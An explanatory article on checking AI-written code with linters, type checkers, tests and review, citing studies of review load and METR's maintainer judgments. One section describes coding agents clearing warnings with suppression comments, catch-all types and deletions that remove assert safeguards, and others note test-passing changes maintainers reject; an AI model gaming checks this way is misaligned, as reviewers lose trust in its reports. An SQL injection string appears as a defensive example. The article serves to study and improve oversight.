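# Checking AI-generated code without reading every line: linters, tests and confidence scores

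## Why AI-generated code strains review, and what an automated check can establish

In code review, a second programmer reads a change to a program before the change takes effect. Review is the main human safeguard in professional software development, and it depends on colleagues being able to keep up with the code being written. A coding agent, meaning an AI model that edits files, runs commands and submits its work with little or no human help, can finish changes faster than people can read them. Teams therefore rely more on automated checks such as compilers, type checkers, linters and tests, and some now add scores that estimate how likely a change is to be correct. Each of these provides some information about the code, but none of them shows that the code is correct.

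### From author to merge

Programmers usually call the current, shared version of a product's source code the main branch. In most teams, nobody edits it directly. The author, human or AI, works on a separate copy, saves progress in small steps called commits, and then proposes merging the result into the main branch. The general term for such a proposal is a "change", though GitHub, the largest host of source code, calls it a "pull request", Meta's engineers call it a "diff", and older projects call it a "patch".

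Submitting a change triggers continuous integration, or CI. A server builds the program with the change and runs the team's static checks, which examine code without running it. It then runs the tests, which execute the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones. If anything fails, the change normally goes back to its author. If everything passes, a reviewer opens the change, sees the added and deleted lines side by side, and comments, asks for revisions or approves. An approved change can be merged into the main branch and is released to users later. If a merged change does harm, the team can revert it by merging a second change that undoes the first.

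Reviewers read code to find defects, but they also judge whether the design will still make sense as the product grows, and they check that the code does what was asked, since code can run flawlessly and still do the wrong thing. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, also describes review as a way for colleagues to share knowledge, feel joint ownership of the code and teach junior engineers how experienced ones think. Review was already difficult before AI, and the 911 developers in a 2016 Microsoft survey put the size of changes among their three main difficulties.

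### More changes than reviewers can read

The most detailed record of the imbalance comes from one company. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business-software firm set its engineers the goal of doubling their output with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the firm's records from January 2024 to April 2026, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 changes. Because developers adopted the AI tools at different times, the study could compare the change in each developer's output after adoption with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. This method is called staggered difference-in-differences. Its weakness here is that developers chose when to start, so if some also changed how they worked that month, the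 tools could look better than they are.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. AI does not account for all of that increase. The researchers' main estimate of the gain within developers is 1.46-fold, and some of their alternative methods give less. Whatever the cause, each reviewer faced about twice as many changes, because the total number grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing grew 1.5-fold. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so a reviewer who meant to read everything would have had, very roughly, three and a half times as many lines to read.

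The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share of all changes on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share that humans approved without comment held steady at around half. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, but their silent approvals roughly doubled. It looks as if reviewers had a roughly fixed amount of careful attention and approved the extra changes with little scrutiny, though the records don't show whether a silent approval followed a careful reading.

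It is harder to tell whether the code got worse. The share of changes that were reverts dipped slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-labelled change merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. He and colleagues treat these results only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because neither measure captures production incidents, defects that emerge slowly or code that becomes hard to maintain. The changes the firm labels as AI-written may also be safer than AI-written changes overall.

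A single company with unlimited tool budgets and a public target is unusual. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) makes the same kind of comparison across 718 firms in its August version, using data from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the activity of engineering teams. Adopting coding agents raised the number of lines written by 30% and pull requests by 23%. To find out whether the extra code became extra product, Chen and Stratton counted resolved issues in Jira, a tool in which teams log tasks and close them once the work is live, as well as completed projects. Neither count rose significantly, and the data ruled out a gain above 12%. Review, the step between writing code and releasing it, took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

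Chen and Stratton revised the paper in November 2026, with 445 million recorded events from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, a newsletter essay on the revision, gives the new estimates:

| After a firm adopts coding agents | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | +13.7% (borderline significance) |
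| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Wait before a reviewer begins | +59.9% |
| Time in active review | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Bug reports per developer | no significant change |

The gain in finished work is now above the maximum given in the August version, so that number is still changing as data accumulate and tools improve. The gap between code written and work finished remains after the revision.

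Woodruff had written that most teams were turning review into a rubber stamp, but withdrew the claim days later on this evidence. Woodruff now sees the delay as a sign that reviewers are catching poor changes and sending them back. This is partly right, since longer active review and more comments suggest closer reading. The longer wait does not, because nobody is checking a change while it sits in a queue. A count of bug reports is also not enough to judge quality. As Woodruff concedes, the paper has no data on outages, and firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most. Hiring would not quickly shorten the queue, because people who already knew the code carried out 82.8% of the reviews, and that familiarity takes time to acquire.

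The two studies seem to disagree about how reviewers respond to the load, with one company approving changes without a close reading and the typical firm reading more closely. Part of the difference must come from the setting, since He and colleagues' company had tied its public goal to merged changes and, late in the period, began to approve some of them automatically. But their data also show closer review. Among changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, the AI-labelled ones drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merge. In one organisation, more changes can go without a close reading while those that somebody does read closely take longer.

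Agents may not be the cause of the thinner reviews. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after agents arrived. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but the same happened among 228 developers in repositories where no agents were active. The review figures from He and colleagues describe one company over time and have no such comparison group. The evidence for a shortage of reviewing capacity is stronger than the evidence that agents change reviewers' habits.

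Other evidence points to the same shortage. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) estimates the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort in producing software, which measures how readily one can replace the other. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions. The estimate was 0.25, low enough that more AI output achieves little unless human effort also grows. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 45% of whom named review capacity as the single biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 47% said their organisations relied on coding agents to review the code those agents had written. A vendor of AI review tools sponsored the survey, so its figures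 warrant some caution. Automated systems are under strain too. In a talk that O'Reilly quotes, Fiona Fung, an engineering director at Anthropic, named CI as a point of strain, along with verification, review and security.

One response is to drop human review. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can now meet every established goal of review at lower cost, including the transfer of knowledge, and that requiring people to approve what agents write gives only the appearance of assurance. The silent approvals at He and colleagues' company give the second claim some support. The first is harder to accept as it stands, because even an excellent summary written by an agent passes knowledge to the team only when someone on the team has taken it in. Replacing human reviewers with automated verification also makes assurance depend entirely on what that verification can establish.

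### What a check can establish

A small Python function makes the difficulty concrete. The request is to shift the digits of a number to the right by a given number of places, with digits that drop off the end returning at the front, and to give back the result as text. If the shift exceeds the number of digits, the function should return the digits reversed. An AI model's version reads:

```python
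def circular_shift(x, shift):
    digits = str(x)
    if shift >= len(digits):
        return digits[::-1]
    cut = len(digits) - shift
    return digits[cut:] + digits[:cut]
```

The second line turns the number into text, `len(digits)` counts its digits, and `digits[::-1]` reverses them. The last two lines cut the text at the right place and swap the pieces. Shifting 12 by 1 correctly gives 21. Shifting 12 by 2 should move the digits all the way around and give 12, because a shift of two does not exceed two digits. The function instead returns 21 because of one extra character in the third line, which tests "greater than or equal" (`>=`) where the request calls for "greater than" (`>`).

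The fault is easy to miss in the code. The program runs, and its answer is wrong only when the shift equals the number of digits. Even then, the answer is correct for numbers that read the same in both directions, such as 7, 11 and 121. Of the 90 two-digit numbers, 81 produce a wrong answer at a shift of 2, and none do at any other shift.

An automated check compares code with a specification, not directly with what people want from the program. A specification states what the code should do, whether in prose, tests, types or formal logic. A pass means that the check found no conflict between the code and the specification on the points and inputs it covers. This rules out certain faults, or at least makes them less likely, but gives no information about the rest. Coverage can be narrow in different ways. For example, a type checker may establish that a function returns text for any number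 it receives, without checking whether the text is correct, while a test checks the whole answer for only one input.

Suppose a team checks `circular_shift` with the rule that the result must contain the same digits as the input. The correct function satisfies this rule, but so does the faulty one, because reversing digits neither adds nor removes any. The check therefore misses the defect. Now suppose the team adds a rule that no result may begin with a zero, which sounds reasonable for numbers. Shifting 10 by 1 correctly gives 01, so the check rejects a correct program. Such false alarms take up reviewers' time, and people learn to ignore a check that raises many of them.

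Both errors can come from a single misreading. If the person or model that writes the check takes "exceeds" to mean "reaches", the check will require 21 when 12 shifts by 2. It will then pass the faulty function and reject the correct one, even though it runs as designed. Running it more often, or on more numbers, would only repeat the mistake, which is most likely to go unnoticed when the same author wrote both the code and the check.

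Even a check that follows the request exactly can't establish whether the request itself is right. Reversing the digits when the shift is larger than the number of digits is an odd requirement, since a programmer might expect the digits to keep rotating. The rule may serve a purpose elsewhere in the product, or whoever wrote the request may have made a mistake. Finding out which requires someone who knows what the function is for, because the answer isn't in the code or the request.

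## Compilers, type checkers and linters

Static checks usually come first because they take seconds or minutes and need no test inputs. GitHub's guide to reviewing AI-generated code recommends running automated tools first, confirming that the program compiles and looking for new warnings. Static checkers differ in how much of a program's behaviour they infer from its text, so the errors that a clean report rules out depend on the tool.

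### What each tool examines

A compiler translates source code into a form that a machine can run. It first parses the code, grouping characters into expressions, statements and functions according to the language's grammar. A missing bracket stops the process here. The compiler then links each name to its definition, a step called name resolution, which fails if the code refers to `lenght` when only `length` exists. Python parses a whole file before running it but looks up most names only when execution reaches them, so a misspelled name in a rarely used branch can go unnoticed for months. Python teams usually use a linter such as Ruff to catch these errors.

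A type is a kind of value, such as a whole number, a piece of text or a list of dates. A type checker tests whether each operation receives types it can handle. Programmers declare some types in annotations, and the checker infers others. If `x` is a whole number and the code contains `digits = str(x)`, the checker infers that `digits` is text, so `len(digits)` is valid and `digits / 2` is an error. The checker also compares each call with the function's definition, which exposes missing arguments and methods that don't exist. Real Python, a tutorial site, gives the example of an agent that calls `read_toml()` on a file path. The name is plausible, but Python's path objects have no such method, and the type checker mypy reports an error.

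A clean report from a strict type checker means no operation will receive the wrong kind of value, provided the annotations are accurate and cover the whole program. Many codebases don't meet that condition. Python's type checkers and TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types, both allow gradual typing, in which programmers annotate part of a program and leave the rest unchecked. Both also have a catch-all type, `Any` in Python and `any` in TypeScript, which switches off most checking for values of that type.

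A linter searches for patterns that its developers regard as mistakes or poor style, such as comparing a variable with itself or writing a very long line. It checks each rule separately, so a clean report means only that it found none of the patterns its enabled rules describe. The approach works because many programming rules correspond to visible features of source code, according to *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, an account by Bessey, Block and colleagues of building the commercial analyser Coverity. For example, code that acquires a lock, which keeps two parts of a program from changing the same data at once, must later release it.

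Matching a pattern isn't enough to check the lock rule, because a function may release the lock on one path and forget it on another. Data-flow analysis follows values and states along the possible paths through the code. Security scanners use a form of it called taint tracking, which this function illustrates:

```python
def find_user(cursor, request):
    name = request.args["name"]
    query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
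    cursor.execute(query)
    return cursor.fetchone()
```

The function builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed. If the visitor types `' OR '1'='1`, the command matches every user and returns the first one in the table. A taint tracker has a list of sources, where untrusted input enters, and a list of sinks, where such input is dangerous. Here it follows the input from `request.args` through `name` and `query` to `cursor.execute`, and reports the path. If the programmer passes the name to the database as a separate parameter, the database treats it only as data and the taint tracker doesn't report a problem.

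A clean taint report covers only the sources, sinks and paths that the scanner recognises. It can't reveal a missing permission check that lets one customer open another's invoices, since no input flows anywhere it shouldn't. Simpler security rules also have gaps. Real Python warns that Ruff and Bandit, a security linter for Python, miss real keys stored under ordinary names because they detect hard-coded passwords by variable name.

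### A fault that passes and one that doesn't

None of these tools would detect the fault in the digit-shifting function from the previous section. The function parses, and every name in it exists. Mypy's strict mode would first require type annotations, but once they were added it would find no type errors, because `>` and `>=` both compare two whole numbers and return true or false. A general rule can't flag either operator as wrong, since each is correct in many programs. The function also passes no untrusted input to a dangerous call. Pylint, another Python linter, would report under its default settings that the function has no docstring, a short description of its purpose, but adding one would not fix the fault.

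A type checker does catch the following error, an example from Gao, Bird and Barr (2017), in *To Type or Not to Type*:

```typescript
function addNumbers(x: number, y: number) {
  return x + y;
}
console.log(addNumbers(3, "0"));
```

Without the two `number` annotations, this program runs as plain JavaScript and prints 30. The quotation marks make `"0"` text, so JavaScript converts the 3 to text as well and joins the two. With the annotations, TypeScript rejects the last line because it puts text where a number belongs. The type checker can't catch a wrong answer from the digit-shifting function, because that function returns text whether its answer is right or wrong.

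### Why no analyser is both exact and complete

Computer scientists call an analyser sound for some class of fault if it never misses one, so that a clean report proves the code has no faults of that class, and complete if it never raises a false alarm. In 1953 the logician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no tool can be both sound and complete, and always give an answer, for any non-trivial property of what programs do, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack.

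A small case shows why. Suppose someone has an analyser that always determines correctly whether a program will ever divide by zero, and runs it on this function:

```python
def f():
    mystery()
    return 1 / 0
```

Let `mystery` be any code that contains no division. `f` divides by zero if `mystery` finishes, but never reaches the division if `mystery` runs forever. The analyser's answer would therefore reveal whether `mystery` finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every program. Replacing the last line with an unsafe database command gives the same result for security flaws.

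An analyser of program behaviour must therefore miss some faults, raise some false alarms or sometimes stop without an answer. Type checkers tend to raise false alarms. Mypy rejects `1 + "a"` even on a line that no input can reach, because Rice's theorem rules out a general method for deciding whether a line is reachable. Commercial bug finders tend to miss defects instead. In a remark quoted in AcaWiki's summary of *A few billion lines of code later*, the Coverity team says that unsoundness was controversial among researchers around 2000 and later became close to standard in commercial products. Van den Broek, in *Static Code Analysis In Java*, describes static analysers as neither sound nor complete. That is true of most tools in daily use, but the theorem allows a tool to be one or the other.

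The theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, so a linter can measure line length perfectly. It also doesn't prevent someone from proving that one particular program meets a precise specification. The digit-shifting function is simple enough for a tool to analyse completely, so the theorem doesn't explain why it passes. It passes because none of these tools has been given a specification of what the function should do when the shift equals the number of digits.

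### How many real bugs the tools find

Gao and colleagues measured how many bugs type checking would have caught in public JavaScript projects on GitHub. They randomly sampled 400 bugs that developers had reported and later fixed. For each one, they went back to the code just before the fix, added type annotations by hand around the faulty lines, and ran two checkers, TypeScript 2.0 and Facebook's Flow 0.30. Each checker reported an error for 60 of the bugs, or 15% (95% confidence interval 11.5% to 18.5%), and together they caught 63.

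The researchers regard 15% as an underestimate, because the bugs had already survived whatever testing and review the projects did, while a type checker also catches mistakes that a programmer fixes before anyone else sees them. The method could also have inflated the figure, because the annotators had read the fix and knew where the fault was and which types would expose it. A team annotating in advance might have chosen looser types. The researchers traced 78% of the bugs that neither checker caught to errors in implementing the specification, the same kind of error as in the digit-shifting function.

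Java bug detectors did worse on a different sample. Habib and Pradel (2018), in *How Many of All Bugs Do We Find?*, ran three widely used detectors on 594 known bugs from 15 Java projects and checked by hand whether each promising warning pointed to the bug. The tools missed the large majority, which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) put at 95.5%, leaving about 27 bugs caught. This doesn't show that type checkers are better than bug detectors, because Java's compiler checks types before a program can run, so the easy type errors were probably gone before anyone collected the sample. The three detectors found mostly different bugs, which is a reason to run more than one.

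Combining static analysers catches more vulnerabilities but also flags more code. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code* tested analysers for C on real programs and found that individual tools missed between 47% and 80% of known vulnerabilities. Combining their results cut this to between 30% and 69%, but the share of functions flagged rose by 15 percentage points. In a codebase of 10,000 functions, that means 1,500 more to inspect.

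Better rules could raise the detection rate. *Can Static Analysis Tools Find More Defects?* (It Will Never Work in Theory, 2023) reports that Mehrpour and LaToza turned problems found by human reviewers into rules and estimated that static analysis might detect as many as three quarters of defects. Reaching that figure would require somebody to write all the rules. The result suggests that teams with coding agents would benefit from turning corrections that reviewers keep making into lint rules, which then apply to every later change with almost no extra effort.

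### What static tools find in agents' code

The studies of older bugs started with known faults and counted how many the tools caught. Most studies of AI-generated code instead run a tool on agents' changes and count the warnings. These counts describe the code that agents submit, but they can't show how many faults the tools missed.

*Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) examined 1,210 bug fixes that five coding agents wrote and Python projects merged. The researchers ran SonarQube, a popular code-quality analyser, on each project before and after the merge. About 16% of the fixes introduced at least one new issue. Of the 1,190 new issues, 1,059 were code smells, SonarQube's term for features such as repeated text or tangled logic that make code harder to maintain. Only 48 were probable bugs, and 23 of those were calls with the wrong number of arguments. Python stops with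 an exception when it reaches such a call, and a type checker can usually find the error in seconds.

The agents' raw counts differed widely, but most of the difference disappeared when Cynthia and colleagues adjusted for the size of the changes. They had no comparable set of human fixes, so their results can't show whether agents do worse than people.

Almukhtar, Ghammam and Ming (2026), in *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests*, studied refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). In 24% of the 2,528 files they could compare, the agent's edits left more Pylint issues than before, and in 20% they left fewer. Overlong lines and missing docstrings were by far the most common new issues, but there were also more serious ones, including 157 undefined variables. Reviewers evidently didn't require a clean report before merging, since 129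 of the 239 merged changes with usable Pylint results added at least one issue, though 73 of those also removed some.

The evidence on security is mixed. Almukhtar and colleagues found that Bandit reported more issues after the agent's edits in 4.7% of files and fewer in 3.5%. These were mostly risky coding habits, not serious vulnerabilities. Cynthia and colleagues found no vulnerabilities but 83 "security hotspots", SonarQube's term for sensitive code that someone should inspect. The absence of vulnerabilities is only weakly reassuring, because they used SonarQube's free edition, which has a narrower security analysis than the paid editions.

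*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real users' sessions with coding agents, classes commits as vibe-coded when the agent wrote practically all of the code. The scanner Semgrep detected new vulnerabilities in these commits at about 3.8 times the rate for commits written by humans alone and 3.2 times the rate for commits that people and agents wrote together. Some of the gap may arise because people who hand everything to an agent are building different kinds of software, and a scanner's findings include false alarms. Even so, the gap is large enough to justify running a security scanner on every change that an agent writes alone.

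### Preventing type errors during generation

A compiler normally reports a type error after the model has written the code, and the model then tries again. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to block the error while the model is still writing.

A language model writes code one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a symbol. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and draws one. Mündler and colleagues' system checks the drawn token before adding it. If no continuation could turn the result into a well-typed program, the system sets that token's probability to zero and draws again. This keeps the unfinished code in the prefix language of well-typed programs, which is the set of all texts that can be completed into a well-typed program.

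An ordinary type checker can't do this, because it checks finished programs and would reject almost any half-written one. The researchers instead built a parser that keeps track of the types of everything written so far and the type that the next expression must have. They added a search for operations that convert one type to the other. In one exercise, the model CodeLlama 34B had stored a number in `num` and begun to write `parseInt(num`, although `parseInt` requires text. Without this system, the model continued with `, 10)`, which doesn't compile. The search found that `.toString()` would turn the number into text, so the system blocked the comma, and the model wrote `.toString()` instead.

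The researchers tested six open-weight models on TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming exercises. When the models wrote functions from a description, compile errors fell by 74.8% on HumanEval and 56.0% on MBPP. Enforcing grammar alone, even perfectly, would have removed only 9.0% and 4.8%, because about 94% of the errors across the experiments were type errors.

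The share of solutions that passed the exercises' tests rose much less, by an average of 3.5% relative to its starting value. For Gemma 2 27B on HumanEval, it rose from 69.5% to 71.2%. The gain was small because most solutions compiled without the constraint, and some of those that compiled only with it were still wrong. Of Gemma 2 27B's 26 such solutions, 17 worked correctly. When the task was to repair programs that didn't compile, the average gain was 37%.

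The method also slowed generation by 39% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP. Some programs still failed to compile because the model, steered away from its first choice, got stuck in a loop and never finished. The prototype covers only part of TypeScript, and the researchers applied it only to solutions that had failed to compile without it. The method needs access to the model's token probabilities, so users of most commercial models would have to wait for the provider to build it in.

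The models in these experiments are far weaker than those of late 2026, and the larger ones already made fewer type errors than the smaller ones. An agent that can run the compiler and fix errors until none remain also produces code that compiles, but takes longer. Type constraints therefore mainly reduce the number of failed attempts. They give a reviewer no more assurance than a type checker does.

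### Which findings should block a merge

The bugs a type checker catches depend heavily on its settings. In Gao and colleagues' sample, TypeScript caught 22 of the 60 bugs it found only because version 2.0 added strict null checking, which stops a program from using a value that may be absent unless the code handles that case first. The option works only if teams switch it on. For AI-generated code, Real Python recommends mypy's strict mode, along with Ruff's rules for undefined names, likely bugs, security problems, outdated constructs and dates without time zones.

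A new project can adopt strict settings from the first day. In an old codebase, strict settings may produce thousands of errors, so teams often block a change only for problems it introduces. To find these, they have to compare reports from before and after the change. But as Almukhtar and colleagues point out, moving a function to another file makes its warnings disappear from the old location. The warnings may then look like new problems in the new file.

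False alarms limit how many warnings a team can treat as blocking. People learn to ignore false alarms, but a coding agent is more likely to act on every one and may damage good code. Real Python mentions code duplicated on purpose to make it faster, and a "secret" that is really a harmless test key. An agent told to clear all warnings could remove either.

Rules about style probably shouldn't block anything. In agents' pull requests that drew no discussion, *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) found that the most common Pylint issues were long lines and duplicated code. An automatic formatter can shorten many of the lines, and duplication calls for judgement. On the evidence so far, a reasonable policy would be:

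| Finding that a change introduces | Response |
|---|---|
| Syntax error, undefined name or type error | Block the merge |
| Untrusted input reaching a dangerous call, or a likely secret | Block until a person has examined it |
| New suppression or catch-all type | Require a reason and show it to the reviewer |
| Duplicated or very complex code | Show it to the reviewer |
| Long line, import order or missing docstring | Fix automatically, without blocking |

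### When an agent silences the warning

When a check can block a merge, an agent can clear the warning by fixing the code or, in most tools, by adding a comment that suppresses it. In Python, `# type: ignore` silences a type checker on one line and `# noqa` silences Ruff. In TypeScript, `// @ts-ignore` hides any error on the next line. Some suppression is legitimate because false alarms are unavoidable, and some research systems use it openly. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an agent that first decides whether a warning is genuine. If it is, the agent repairs the code. Otherwise it suppresses the warning, guided by its own explanation. The safety of this approach depends on the agent's first decision, which may never be reviewed by anyone else.

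*AgenticTyper* (2026) uses agents to add types to old JavaScript projects. When the agents can't resolve an error without changing what the program does, they suppress it. They mark apparent bugs for human attention and give legitimate code a neutral explanation. As a safeguard, after every edit the system converts the code to plain JavaScript, which removes all the type information, and compares the result with the original. Any difference means that the agent has changed the program's behaviour as well as its types.

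Catch-all types have much the same effect as suppressions and are harder to notice. Lee, Hassan and Hindle (2026), in *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, compared 545 agent-written TypeScript changes involving types with 269 by humans. Agents added `any` an average of 2.16 times per change, and humans 0.24 times. Agents also used more type assertions, which tell the checker to accept the type the programmer states, and more `!` operators, which assert that a value is present. Lee and colleagues report no adjustment for the size of the changes, so larger changes could account for part of the ninefold gap. The reported effect size is modest, at 0.32 standard deviations. With averages this low, that implies that a minority of changes contributed most of the `any`s.

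Humans often use the catch-all type, so its presence alone proves little. In *To Type or Not to Type?*, Bogner and Merkel (2022) counted roughly one `any` per 100 lines across 305 TypeScript projects. Projects that used `any` more often had slightly more code smells, but no larger share of commits that fixed bugs. *Toward a Corpus Study of the Dynamic Gradual Type* (2025) identified eight patterns in how Python projects use `Any`, and in some of them a precise type was available. The catch-all type can still lead to bugs. *From Logic to Toolchains* (2026), which classified 633 bugs in TypeScript projects, gives bypassing a check with `as any` as an example of a type error.

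Agents can also remove warnings without leaving a marker to search for. Almukhtar and colleagues examined 100 cases by hand from the agents' commits that removed the most warnings. They recorded a suppression comment only once. The most common operation was deleting code, with 42 instances. Some of that code was surely dead, but a deletion can also remove a safeguard. Bandit, for example, warns about `assert` statements, which stop a program when a condition fails, because Python skips them when it runs in optimised mode. Agents removed the `assert` 16 times and replaced it with a permanent check only 4 times.

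A short script in CI can look for most of this. It can count the suppression comments, catch-all types and type assertions that a change adds, and list them at the top of the review. Mypy's strict mode reports `# type: ignore` comments that no longer suppress anything. TypeScript does the same for `@ts-expect-error` but not for `@ts-ignore`, so `@ts-expect-error` is the better choice. Changes to the files that configure the checks should need approval from a person, because one edited line there can disable a rule for the whole project. Deletions are harder to screen, because when a warning disappears along with the code that caused it, someone has to find out what that code was for.

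## What passing tests show about a change

Unlike the static checks, a test includes an answer that the digit-shifting function should return, though only for one input at a time. In these two Python tests, the expected answer is on the right of each `assert` line:

```python
def test_shift_within_the_number():
    assert circular_shift(12, 1) == "21"

def test_shift_past_the_end():
    assert circular_shift(12, 3) == "21"
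```

Both tests are reasonable. One covers an ordinary shift, and the other covers the special rule for shifts larger than the number of digits. Together they execute every line of the function, and both pass. But the function wrongly returns 21 when 12 is shifted by 2, a case neither test tries. Adding `assert circular_shift(12, 2) == "12"` would expose the fault, but someone would have to think of that case.

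The two tests are also weaker than they look. Both expect 21, which is 12 reversed, so a function that ignored the shift and always reversed the digits would pass.

### Where the expected result comes from

A test is only as reliable as its source of expected results, which software engineers call the test oracle. Here the oracle is a person who read the request and worked out the answers by hand. Another program can also serve as the oracle. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a post by Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, describes a task in which an agent must write a faster version of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The tests compare the new version's answers with those of the original. A general rule, such as the rule that shifting must preserve the digits, can cover many more inputs but checks less of each answer. Some teams record a program's current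 output and require later versions to match it, which preserves any existing faults.

### Tests of new behaviour and tests of old behaviour

Some tests check that a change does what it is supposed to do, while others check that it hasn't broken anything that already worked. SWE-bench, a benchmark in which AI models fix reported problems in public Python projects, has a separate set of tests for each purpose. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that one set fails on the original code and passes once the problem is fixed, while the other set, the regression tests, passes both before and after. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, calls the sets fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass. The model has to write a change that passes both sets without seeing either.

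Suppose an agent repairs the digit-shifting function by replacing `>=` with `>`. The test with a shift of 2 fails before the repair and passes after it, which is evidence that the repair worked. The tests with shifts of 1 and 3 pass both times. They show that the repair did not break those cases, but they would also have passed without the repair.

CI normally runs the tests only on the changed code, so a passing run doesn't show whether the tests would also have passed before the change. Reviewers can find out by running the new tests on the old code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of coding agents' fixes for slow code, checked the tests that came with 28 merged fixes. In 17 cases, the tests passed on the unfixed code. Such tests may still protect the program's existing behaviour, but they are no evidence that the fix made anything faster.

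### How maintainers judged changes that passed

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked project maintainers to judge whether AI-written changes that passed the tests were good enough to merge. The changes were for tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that engineers had screened to remove broken or unclear ones. METR recruited four active maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 changes to their own projects, covering 95 tasks. Five models had written the changes, from an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

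The maintainers worked in GitHub, as they normally would. They accepted each change or requested revisions, and gave a main reason for any rejection. METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written a change. METR acknowledges that this blinding was imperfect, because AI-written code can have a recognisable style and maintainers might remember a human change that their project had merged. The maintainers also saw different solutions to the same problem, but METR found no sign that this made them stricter or more lenient over time.

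Reviewers don't always agree, even about good code. To measure this, METR included 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged and that pass the benchmark's tests, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Most of the others were probably near misses, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the human changes as at least four-fifths of the way to being mergeable. Standards may also have changed since the original merges.

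METR divided the maintainers' acceptance rates for AI changes by the 68% baseline. Suppose a model's changes pass the tests on 56% of tasks and maintainers accept them on 21%, a raw gap of 35 percentage points. Dividing 21 by 0.68 gives about 31, which reduces the gap to 25 points. The human changes all pass the tests, so the baseline for the test score is 100% and the score stays at 56%.

Across the five models, the gap averaged 34.9 points before adjustment and 24.2 points after. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even after allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency. Without that allowance, the maintainers' acceptance rates were between a third and a half of the test scores.

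The adjustment assumes that maintainers would turn down good AI changes as often as they turned down the human ones. The baseline also comes from only 47 changes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 80%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. In the example above, the adjusted gap would be 18 points with a 55% baseline and 30 points with an 80% baseline, so there is still a gap, but its size is less certain than 24.2 suggests. The gap also varied by project, from about 18 points for scikit-learn to 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest changes, so it is unclear whether the project or the reviewer was stricter.

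### Why the maintainers rejected them

METR sorted most rejections into poor code quality, damage to other code, and core functionality failures, in which the change didn't solve the reported problem or had bugs of its own. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, a news report on the study, a "meaningful chunk" of the rejections were for basic functional errors. The tests had missed these errors, so style complaints don't explain the whole gap.

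The reasons changes fell short varied by model. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, many more attempts passed the tests but fell short only on code quality, and the share that maintainers would accept barely rose. A model can therefore pass many more tests without producing many more changes that are ready to merge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality, while GPT-5 was much weaker on it than the Anthropic models.

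METR also estimated the task length, in human working time, at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 fails half the time. It was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests, and about 8 minutes when maintainers judged success. These estimates are rough because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths.

Some features of the study made the AI changes look worse than they would in practice. Each model had one attempt with no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. An agent could probably fix many of the style problems after one comment, and METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't meet the maintainers' standards. The maintainers also had no working CI because the changes applied to old versions of the projects, but METR told them that the changes had passed the benchmark's tests.

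METR also helped the models by removing leftover debugging files and asking maintainers to ignore missing tests, which would often hold up a real change. The tasks were also small, with human solutions averaging about 17 changed lines, so the results may not apply to large features.

### Evidence from 2026 models

The newest model METR studied dates from late 2025, and coding agents have improved a lot since then. METR found weak evidence that maintainers' acceptance rates rose more slowly than test scores, but the difference was not statistically significant among models that were the best available at their release. The Decoder reports that Joel Becker, who co-wrote the study, expects improving models to close even large gaps quickly.

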